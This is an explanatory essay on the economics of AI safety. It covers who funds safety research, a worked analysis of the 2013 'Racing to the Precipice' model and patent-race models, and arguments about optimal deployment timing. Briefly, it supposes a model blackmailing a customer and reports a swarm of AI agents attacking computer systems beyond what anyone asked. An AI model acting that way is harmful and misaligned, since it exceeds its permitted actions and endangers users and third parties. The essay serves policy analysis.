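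Safety research can raise the total risk even if it doesn't make any model more capable. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. Its new model has a 2% chance, so the developer doesn't release it. If safety research then lowers the chance to 0.9%, the developer releases the model, and the public faces a 0.9% risk instead of almost none. If the developer would have released the model anyway, the same research cuts the risk by more than half. The value of safety research therefore depends a good deal on whether the leading developer would hold back a model it thought was too dangerous.

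The category is still useful, but a funder has to subtract the harm a project might do from its benefits, and should distrust the "safety" label. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", in which developers describe advances in capability as safety work. A subsidy for anything called safety would encourage this. The cautious response is to pay first for work that is easy to separate from capability advances, but this has a drawback, because a shutdown mechanism is of limited use if nobody can tell when to trigger it.

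### Why rivals might share

Developers may also have a selfish reason to give their safety findings away, because one developer's safety failure could reduce sales for all of them. A customer whose model fails at a task can try a competitor's and see whether it does better. But if a model blackmails a customer, competitors can't easily show that theirs never would, because such failures are rare, and the customer may give up on AI products altogether.

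Suppose an accident at one company would cost a rival $200 million in lost business, and the rival has a safety finding that would make the accident 5 percentage points less likely. The rival gains an expected $10 million by giving the finding away, and will do so if secrecy is worth less than that. American nuclear utilities acted on a similar incentive after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They set up a shared institute to inspect their plants and spread good practice, because another accident at any one of them would have hurt them all.

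AI companies do contribute to shared research. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the British-led fund of that name has the support of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, along with several governments and charities. OpenAI's share was £5.6 million of a total of about £27 million, as the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced in February 2026. In OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company put its grant at $7.5 million and said that no single organisation could make AGI safe for everyone. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

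The argument about shared reputation is much more persuasive about why companies would publish safety findings than about why they would fund the research. A company that already has a finding can send it to rivals at almost no cost. But suppose a finding would cost $100 million to produce, and would be worth $30 million to the company that funds it and $120 million to its rivals. The company will count only its own $30 million when deciding whether to fund the work. We should therefore expect the industry to share findings freely but invest too little in producing them. The argument also doesn't apply to some safety improvements that customers can see. A model that refuses fewer harmless requests is a better product, so its developer may prefer to keep the technique to itself. And fear of a shared scandal doesn't protect anyone from a catastrophe that would leave no customers.

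### Who pays now, and who else could

Most of the recent growth in independent funding has come from philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of this is certain and the rest depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs.

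The OpenAI Foundation is another large source of funding. In spring 2026, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants, though these also cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, estimated that companies, governments, universities and charities together spent less than $400 million a year on alignment. This rough upper bound equalled 0.3% of the venture capital invested in AI start-ups in 2024. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit more than twice as much in a year, though on a somewhat wider range of work. Even so, $1 billion is about 0.001% of the world's annual output, whereas Jones's basic calculation supports spending 15.8% of GDP.

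Under Samuelson's condition, whether safety research is underfunded depends on what the next dollar would achieve, which the gap between those two percentages does not measure. Coefficient Giving says that its main constraint is now its own staff's time and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. In the short run, extra money may mostly raise salaries. Resolution pays well above academic and charitable norms but cannot match the shares that leading AI companies offer their employees. Higher pay can still attract mathematicians and engineers who would otherwise work on something else, and independent researchers are freer to publish what they find. The case for more funding is therefore stronger over several years than over several months.

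Philanthropy is also an odd way to fund a public good this important. It works because some donors care about strangers, which free riding neither prevents nor encourages. Much of the new money may also come from the AI industry itself. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of donations depends on AI companies going public. Safety funding would then be most plentiful when investors were most enthusiastic about AI capabilities, and scarce after a crash.

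Public funding is the standard remedy, but the public programmes described here are small so far. The Alignment Project's first round came to about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's grant. In February the British government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the AI Security Institute now says a similar programme is unlikely this year. Leigh argues that governments hold back because each hopes another country will pay, and because a government that prevents a disaster has nothing to show voters.

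An international fund would deal with the first of these. Fox proposed that the 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes contribute 1% of their research and development budgets. He estimated that this would increase world spending on alignment almost tenfold, though the multiple would be smaller now because he used a 2025 baseline. Because discovery is a best-effort good, the fund could succeed with only a few rich countries, if they were willing to let the rest of the world benefit.

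*Prizes* pay only for success. If a project costs $100 million and has a 50% chance of working, a prize of $200 million would just make it worth trying, and the winner would have to publish the result. A patent would instead let the inventor charge for a method that the most careless developer needs to adopt. It is hard to know when someone has won a prize, though. Judges can check a mathematical proof or a newly discovered flaw in an existing model, but they cannot easily check that a method will control a system that nobody has built yet. Prizes therefore suit well-defined problems better than open-ended research, and they favour teams that can afford to lose.

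Shared evaluation bodies spread the cost of testing. An organisation that learns how to find deception in one company's model can use that skill at the next company, and outsiders have more reason to believe its results than the developer's own. OpenAI began a version of this in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that participants in an expert dialogue generally agreed that evaluation should not be left to government institutes alone.

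Such bodies could also handle findings that are too dangerous to publish. Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries that share a safety technique but withhold the details that would help someone build a more dangerous system. This makes the research less open, and so less of a public good, but it reduces the harm that open publication might do.

They also worry that calling safety a public good could let the leading developers do too little, because everyone may leave a shared duty to someone else. A requirement to share every finding could also discourage companies from doing the research. Neither problem arises if governments pay for general discoveries and each developer pays to make its own models safe.

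## The view that racing makes every developer cut safety

A developer that is able to make its models safe may still decide not to if the work takes months and a rival would use those months to get ahead. On the racing view, this pressure alone could cause a catastrophe.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Writers on AI still rely on it. For instance, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the model and warns that whoever is willing to abandon safety may be the first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The model is small enough to work through in full, and it supports a weaker claim than people usually take from it.

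### How the race works

There are *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

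Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. If both choose total safety, A wins by 0.5 to 0.2. If B lowers its safety to 0.6, its score rises to 0.6 and it wins instead, but its AI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

The value of μ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting safety. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 10, a skilled team can easily give up that point and still win. If μ is 0.1, skill hardly matters and the most reckless team nearly always wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, interprets μ as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

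A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a successful AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity: how much a team loses when a rival succeeds instead of itself. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. (Some teams might hate each other enough to prefer the disaster, but Armstrong and colleagues leave that case out.)

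These payoffs cover only the teams in the race. A lone team would choose total safety, because it would have no one to beat and would lose everything in a disaster. So all the danger in the 2013 model comes from rivalry, whereas in the externality argument even a lone developer takes too much risk.

### How much safety the teams choose

The answer depends on what the teams know about one another's capabilities, and Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium for three cases.

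Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. "Racing to the Precipice" describes this as close to the real state of AI research in 2013. Organisations knew how much money and talent they had, but they didn't know how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Since nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε.

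1. The cut changes the result only if the team was behind its best rival by less than ε. Capabilities fall evenly across a range of length μ, so the chance of this is about ε/μ, however many rivals there are.
2. If the team wins, its expected payoff is about *s*. If a rival wins, it is *s*(1 − *e*). Winning is therefore worth *se* more than losing.
3. The expected gain from the cut is ε × *se*/μ.
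4. The cut also has a cost. With probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The expected cost is ε/*n*.
5. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives **s = μ/(en)**. If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

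If five teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2 all start at total safety, every team cuts. A cut of 0.01 adds 0.005 to a team's expected payoff by raising its chance of winning, and subtracts 0.002 by raising the risk of disaster. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At *s* = 0.4, the gain has shrunk to 0.002 and the cutting stops. The risk of disaster is then 60%, and each team's expected payoff has dropped from 0.20 to 0.08. As in a prisoner's dilemma, all five would prefer to return to total safety, but none would stay there if the others did.

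With two teams and the same numbers, a team that cuts 0.01 from total safety gains 0.005 and loses 0.005, so neither team has a reason to cut, and the risk is zero. Even in this model, then, racing does not make every developer cut safety.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not the others'. A strong team can take more precautions than a weak one and remain competitive, so each team's level of safety depends on *x*. In the resulting Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each team does the best it can given its beliefs about its rivals' capabilities. The most capable team still wins, so a team with capability *x* wins with probability (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that all its rivals are weaker.

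A cut in safety gains more ground here than it did before. Stronger rivals also take more precautions, so the scores lie closer together than the capabilities do. If safety rises with capability at the rate *s*′, a cut of ε lets a team overtake rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − *s*′) higher than its own. Setting the gain equal to the cost and cancelling common terms leaves

*se*(*n* − 1)/(1 − *s*′) = *x*.

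The solution is a straight line, **s = x/(en − e + 1)**, again with a maximum of 1. When *e* = 1, the divisor is the number of teams. With μ = 2, the stronger of two teams has an average capability of 4/3, so its average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. The strongest of five teams has a higher average capability, 5/3, but the divisor is now five, so its average safety is 1/3 and the risk is 2/3.

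If everyone's capability is public, only the leader and the runner-up matter. Let *s* be the leader's safety and Δ its advantage in capability. To win, the runner-up must set its own safety slightly below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up will undercut the leader if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or total safety if Δ/*e* is above 1.

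With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can stay ahead only with a safety level of 0.3 or less, however capable it is. The average lead is μ/(*n* + 1), which is 2/3 for two teams and 1/3 for five when μ = 2. The risk is 5/12 for two teams and about 0.67 for five. The two-team risk is higher than the 1/3 that the average lead would suggest, because safety can't exceed 1 even when the lead does.

### What raises the risk, and when it doesn't

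These are the probabilities of disaster when *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Only its own | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Everyone's | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. If teams know nothing about capabilities, their own included, each extra rival lowers a team's chance of winning, so the team has less to lose by making its AI more dangerous. If all capabilities are public, adding teams to the same range of capability shrinks the leader's advantage.

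Adding teams lowers the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut safety then, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams than with two.

More enmity always increases the risk unless it is already zero. For five teams and μ = 2, the probabilities are:

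| What each team knows | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Only its own | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Everyone's | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.12 |

The column for *e* = 1 is extreme, since few developers would consider a competitor's success as bad as a catastrophe. But mild rivalry can also be dangerous in a close race. At *e* = 0.1, each team considers a rival's success nine-tenths as good as its own, yet the risk is still 12% when capabilities are public, because the top two teams are sometimes almost level.

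The most surprising result is that information can increase the risk. The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, because they can't tell when cutting safety would help them win. Once teams learn their own capabilities, the weak ones discover that they can win only by cutting safety. If they also learn everyone else's, a leader may discover that a rival is just behind it, which gives it a reason to cut safety too. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from true information.

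Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on enmity and on μ, the maximum capability. If μ is high, public information is much worse, because a disaster then requires only that the top two teams be close, whereas with private information it requires that every team be weak. But public information can be safer if μ and enmity are both low. With two teams, an enmity of *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42% if capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own. A leader that knows its rival's capability can choose total safety with a lead of just 0.5, but a team that knows only its own would need a capability of 1.5, which is above the maximum.

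Real developers know some, but not all, of what their rivals' models can do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out that the capabilities of models on the market are public, while those of models still inside a company are often private. It assumes that rivals learn about the private capabilities after a delay.

The information result deserves less confidence than the results about enmity and the number of teams. It assumes that teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to what they later see, and newer models reach the opposite result. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that firms go further when they learn more slowly of a rival's decision to stop, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that labs slow down if they all publish their capability findings at once.

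### What the model leaves out

In a one-shot model of the race, teams choose their level of safety, one team wins, and the game ends. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, the race takes many rounds, and participants who follow safety procedures pay more and move more slowly in each one. Repetition can encourage safety, because a team that cuts corners in one round may face retaliation in a later one. The race may also never end, with teams continually competing to stay ahead.

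The model also leaves out learning during development. A team cannot become more careful after finding alarming behaviour in its half-built AI, although this is when a real company would be most likely to change its mind.

There is no regulator, but if one could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.9 on the five teams in the first example, they would all be at 0.9 and the risk would fall from 60% to 10%.

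In the model, all teams feel the same enmity towards each other, whereas a real company may fear one rival far more than the rest. The teams also know exactly how dangerous their own AI is. A team that believed its safety level was 0.9 when it was 0.5 could cause a disaster without deciding to take that risk.

In the model, safety work always slows a team down, but some safety work also improves the product, as OpenAI found when it used human feedback to train ChatGPT. Teams would do that work in any race. They would have a reason to cut only the precautions that slow them down, so the danger would be smaller than in the model, though it would not disappear.

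These omissions mostly make the model too pessimistic. But in the model only the winner can cause a disaster, which leaves out the danger from losing teams. A reckless company in third place might build something dangerous a few months after the leader.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged several of these simplifications but still thought the model was useful. The journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), is a little more cautious. Its abstract says the results could help make AI safer if they "persist in more realistic models and analysis".

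### The older patent-race models

Economists have studied races of this kind since the 1970s. Armstrong and his co-authors cite none of that work, but Gan discusses their 2013 model alongside it, as do Fudenberg and Koh. The older models help show which results to trust, because small changes in their assumptions sometimes reversed their conclusions.

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury 1979) models a race in which identical firms pay for research up front, each finishes at a random date, and the first to finish wins the whole prize. Spending more makes an early finish more likely. Adding firms makes each one spend less, but the invention still arrives sooner because more firms are trying. Each firm also spends more than would be best for all of them together, since much of the effort duplicates what others are doing.

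Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed the model so that each firm pays a fixed cost at the start and then keeps paying for research until someone succeeds. With this change, adding firms makes each one spend *more*. Gan reaches a similar result for AI labs, provided that the total danger at a given level of research doesn't depend on the number of labs.

In these models, racing too hard wastes money but doesn't endanger anyone. In the 2013 model, by contrast, teams gain speed by cutting safety rather than by spending more, which makes competition dangerous.

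The patent literature also has a counterpart to the leader's advantage, Δ. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) describes models in which firms compete hardest when their knowledge is about equal. A firm that falls far enough behind gives up, and the leader can then proceed as if it had no rivals. Gilbert compares this to a sailing race, where the boat in front only has to block the wind of the boats behind it.

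But this result depends on what gives a firm its lead. In a later model by Ulrich Doraszelski, a leading firm can spend less and rely on what it has already learned while the laggard spends more to catch up, so competition isn't necessarily fiercest between equals. Gilbert concludes that economists have many models of competition and innovation, and have to know which one fits a given market. The same is true of AI, so the 2013 model can't establish that a close race is the most dangerous in every case, though the claim is plausible.

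### Mergers, trust and shared aims

The most direct practical lesson Armstrong and colleagues drew is to encourage teams to merge. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, merging five teams into two cuts the risk from 60% to zero when teams have no information, and from 67% to 42% when all information is public. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safer rival and start helping it is in effect an advance offer to merge.

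This arithmetic treats a merged team as no stronger than any other, but the effect on safety would depend on which teams merged. If the leader absorbed the runner-up, its advantage would probably grow and it could put more effort into safety. If the runner-up merged with the third-place team, it might catch up with the leader, and the race would become more dangerous even with fewer teams.

"Racing to the Precipice" also recommends reducing enmity by building trust between nations and groups, agreeing on common aims, sharing discoveries and working on joint projects. Teams that trusted each other could also agree to take more precautions than they would in equilibrium. A windfall clause, in which a company promises in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, could have a similar effect, because its rivals would have less to lose from being beaten if they shared in the proceeds.

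Sharing discoveries can reduce enmity but also shrink the leader's lead, which may leave the world no safer than before. Suppose a leader is 0.4 ahead and enmity is 1, so its safety level is 0.4. If sharing halves enmity, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8. But if sharing also halves the lead, the level stays at 0.4.

A different approach is to direct research towards kinds of AI where recklessness gives little advantage, which would raise μ. Armstrong and colleagues thought this might be the best available option, though they expected μ to depend mostly on the technology itself. They advise teams to share more about their capabilities when enmity and μ are low, and to keep them secret otherwise. They admit that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

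### How policy researchers used the model

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda written at Oxford, made races one of the field's central topics. He defined a technology race by its large rewards for being ahead. He argued that developers in such a race will feel pressure to choose "a sub-optimal level of caution" and may sacrifice transparency and accountability as well as safety.

Dafoe cites the 2013 model but treats its main lesson, that races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, as an open question. He also cites a model in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. If close races are worse, he suggests, leading developers should arguably try to stop their capabilities from spreading to others. This conflicts with the advice to share discoveries, and the 2013 model can't resolve the conflict without figures for how far sharing would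 reduce enmity and the leader's margin.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, describes the race to the bottom as a collective action problem. It defines this as a situation in which every company would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to do better by taking less care, given what it thinks the others will do. This definition covers both prisoner's dilemmas and coordination problems.

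"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" identifies five things that make cooperation on safety more likely. A company is more willing to be careful if it trusts the others to be careful too, if everyone gains a lot when all are careful, and if it loses little by being the only careful one. It is also more willing if it would gain little by being careless while its rivals are careful, and if everyone would lose badly if all of them hurried.

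Small changes in these conditions can affect whether a company should be careful. In the coordination problem between companies A and B, A should be careful only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be careful. If some protection raises A's payoff for being careful alone from 0 to 0.5, that threshold falls to about 33%.

Askell and colleagues recommend correcting false beliefs about rivals, doing joint research, opening AI development to more oversight, and rewarding high standards or penalising low ones. Their support for openness is compatible with the 2013 warning about information, which concerned what rivals know about each other's capabilities. A company could build trust by letting inspectors confirm that it had tested a model properly, without revealing to rivals how capable the model was and therefore how close the race was.

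Askell and colleagues are also less sure than Armstrong and colleagues that the race will happen. Companies race only if being first is valuable, and in many markets later entrants do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Askell and colleagues therefore present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, and say that examples in which companies choose only once probably make cooperation look harder than it is.

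They also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal by reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. Drug companies still race, but these pressures keep safety at a level that regulators and consumers generally accept. The same pressures appeared weaker for AI in 2019.

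## The view that developers already have enough reason to be careful

Optimists about AI think developers already face pressures like those that keep drug companies careful, even where the law is weak. They add that fast development can benefit outsiders as well as endanger them, so a developer that seems rushed may be going at about the right pace.

### Developers would die too

A factory owner can avoid the smoke by living upwind, but if releasing a model had a serious chance of killing everyone, the people deciding on the release would be risking their own lives and their children's. They would also gain little from the extra money. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) finds that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble their lives on a higher income, because more money adds little to a life that is already comfortable. So a developer that goes ahead must believe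 that the danger is small. If that belief is wrong, the remedy is better evidence about the danger rather than a tax on causing it.

This argument is persuasive about large risks but not about small ones. The developer in the earlier example is worth $500 billion and can gain $20 billion by skipping tests, which adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose it has 10,000 employees who value their own lives at $10 million each, or $100 billion in total. Counting their lives raises the developer's expected loss from $0.5 billion to $0.6 billion, so the early release is still very profitable. The employees would have to value their lives at nearly $2 billion each to change the decision. With their lives counted at $10 million each, the developer would hold back if the added risk exceeded about 3.3 percentage points, rather than 4. The limit for society was 0.02 percentage points,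 even for a catastrophe far short of extinction.

Wanting to survive can even be a reason to hurry, because people face other dangers while they wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers when to deploy a superintelligent system that would protect its owners from those other dangers. Let δ be the yearly risk from everything else, and let λ be the rate at which safety work reduces the risk from the system itself. The best time to deploy is when the system's risk has fallen to

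δ / (δ + λ).

Suppose the risk from deploying an AI system falls at a rate λ of 10% for each year of delay. If something else has a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity each year, someone acting for the whole species would wait until the system's risk was about 1%. But a government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war would deploy at about 9%. The government would be taking too much risk for humanity even if it were perfectly informed and wanted badly to survive.

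Selfish people should still want a good deal of safety work. In Jones's simulations, the best amount of spending for them averages 8.1% of GDP a year. But they would choose this amount if everyone paid, whereas a selfish person acting alone would free ride.

Some developers may still be making an honest mistake about the danger, and competition makes such mistakes matter more. If ten developers estimate the risk differently, the one with the lowest estimate will probably release first.

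### Customers pay for safe models

A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice will lose customers, so it should be willing to pay more for a model that doesn't. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this kind of market. One company provides a language model to several competing firms. The model lowers their costs but sometimes causes accidents, which damage their reputations or lead to fines. Events happen in this order:

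1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. It bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides whether to pay for more safety training of its own.
4. The firms compete for customers.

The provider doesn't pay for accidents, but it can charge more for a safer model.

In this model, competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, and it ignores their losses. Suppose five firms sell moderately similar products (γ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation) and doubling the safety data halves the avoidable accidents. Tsoy's formulas then give a safety level about 53% above the level that maximises the industry's profit.

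But more competition can also reduce safety, because each firm sells less and so loses less from an accident. With the same figures, going from two firms to five lowers the safety level by about 17%, unless the provider makes up the difference.

The provider, which corresponds to a frontier developer, may spend too little on safety because its work helps every firm, but it gets only part of the value when it bargains over fees. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each bargains separately.

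Tsoy studies everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks, and the result probably doesn't extend to them. The travel agency wants accurate legal advice because its own customers notice mistakes. It gains almost nothing when a model refuses to help a terrorist, since the victims of an attack would mostly be strangers. Customers also can't compare developers' records on catastrophes that haven't happened. Market demand would reduce catastrophic risk mainly where the same training prevents both kinds of failure, for example by making a model follow instructions more reliably.

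### A careful company can raise the standard

Even where customers don't yet demand safety, one company might change what they expect. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explains that the company wanted to show that a developer could be careful and still succeed commercially, and to make safety something that AI companies compete on. Customers, regulators and job applicants can ask a company why it doesn't let outsiders inspect its models once a rival does.

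The prisoner's dilemma between companies A and B shows how strong this pressure must be. Suppose when only one company is careful, some customers switch to it, moving an amount *x* from the hurrying company's payoff to the careful one's. The payoff for being careful alone rises from 0 to *x*, and the payoff for hurrying alone falls from 5 to 5 − *x*. If *x* is more than 2, each company does better by being careful, whatever the other does. If *x* is 1.5, a careful company can survive against a rival that hurries, but the rival has no reason to copy it.

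A possible example comes from autumn 2026. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and in November OpenAI described its own plan for evaluators to work inside the company. But OpenAI also had another reason to act. A swarm of its AI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

Rivals are most likely to copy precautions that take little time. Giving evaluators access need not delay a release by much, but a company that holds back a model for six months could lose its lead, and few customers would reward it for waiting. A careful company also has to stay near the front to influence the others, so it adds another fast competitor to the race. In the 2013 racing model, adding teams usually increased the danger. Amodei still wants a race to the top, but he now thinks developers must also slow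 down together.

### Delay has victims

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI could cure most diseases, more people would die with every month of delay. The people saved by an early cure would benefit far more than they paid the developer. This would be a *positive* externality, and a developer that ignored it might develop AI too slowly.

Bostrom makes this argument on behalf of everyone now alive in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette.

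An added extinction risk of 0.1 percentage points would kill eight million people on average, about as many as now die in 47 days. A developer that took this risk would still save lives on balance if its release put an end to nearly all ordinary deaths more than 47 days sooner. Few releases could plausibly do that, but the first superintelligence might.

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without it and 1,400 years with it, which is how long they would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true if *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

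The limit is much lower if people can wait while safety research continues. It is then best to launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. This is close to Binder's formula, with ordinary death in place of extinction. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the limit is about 19%. If the risk started at 20%, people should wait about eight months, and if it started at 50%, more than nine years.

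Jones (2023) asks how much risk is worth taking for faster economic growth. In one version of his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but has a one-off chance of killing everyone. The largest chance worth taking depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
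| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite income isn't worth much risk, because additional goods soon add little to people's enjoyment. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more, because extinction would take away years of life.

In a simpler version, each year of 10% growth carries a fixed risk of extinction. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gained. At that risk, if γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for 55 times as much consumption. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when the total risk reaches 4%. But if the yearly risk is 2%, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, which is more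 than the gain, so they should never start. Jones made up both risks as illustrations, so the example mainly shows how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

These calculations leave out a lot. Bostrom says in a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had also planned to consider the view that reducing extinction risk comes first, but set it aside. Benefits may also arrive more slowly than dangers. Jones argues that growth depends on automating nearly all of the "weak links" in the economy, whereas an attacker can do great harm by breaking just one.

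Even if the calculations are right, they concern how much risk humanity should accept. A developer could still skip cheap tests that would cause no delay.

Some delays are also worthwhile. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to let safety improve during a pause, and results from corrected code showed that pausing was best in some cases. Bostrom often finds it best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist, which fits the advice to reach AGI quickly better than the advice to pause before deployment.

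Bostrom does not endorse a particular policy, and he warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause voluntarily and use up its lead. But he puts current leads at only a few months, so competition could prevent the pause that his models support.

### Losing to a rival state

Governments have their own reason to hurry. If a country slows down, a hostile rival might build AGI first, and some people think this would be worse than the added risk of an accident. On this view, a developer that rushes protects its fellow citizens.

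*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before rejecting it. Supporters of racing believe that AGI is possible soon, that a country with sole control of it could dominate the world, and that a dangerous rival is racing or soon will be. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", and a US government commission recommended an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project. Some supporters add that slowing down would do little for safety, because researchers need advanced models to study.

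Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then change two of these payoffs.

They reduce the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1, because they think a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit. Making AI follow its owners' intentions would not stop the owners from misusing it, or stop a frightened rival from starting a war to prevent AGI. Safety tests also lose much of their value if a country can't risk stopping when one fails.

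They reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not be enough to dominate. A rival that fell behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

These changes aren't enough to make holding back the better choice. If the rival holds back, a country now gets 3 either way. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So racing is still the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will race, as long as the country's choice doesn't affect the rival's.

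The reply therefore depends on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's further claim that racing provokes the rival to race. Suppose the rival will certainly race if the country does, and will race with probability *q* if it doesn't. Racing then gives the country a payoff of 1 and holding back gives it an expected payoff of 3(1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is below two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold means little, but a country's influence over its rival clearly matters a great deal.

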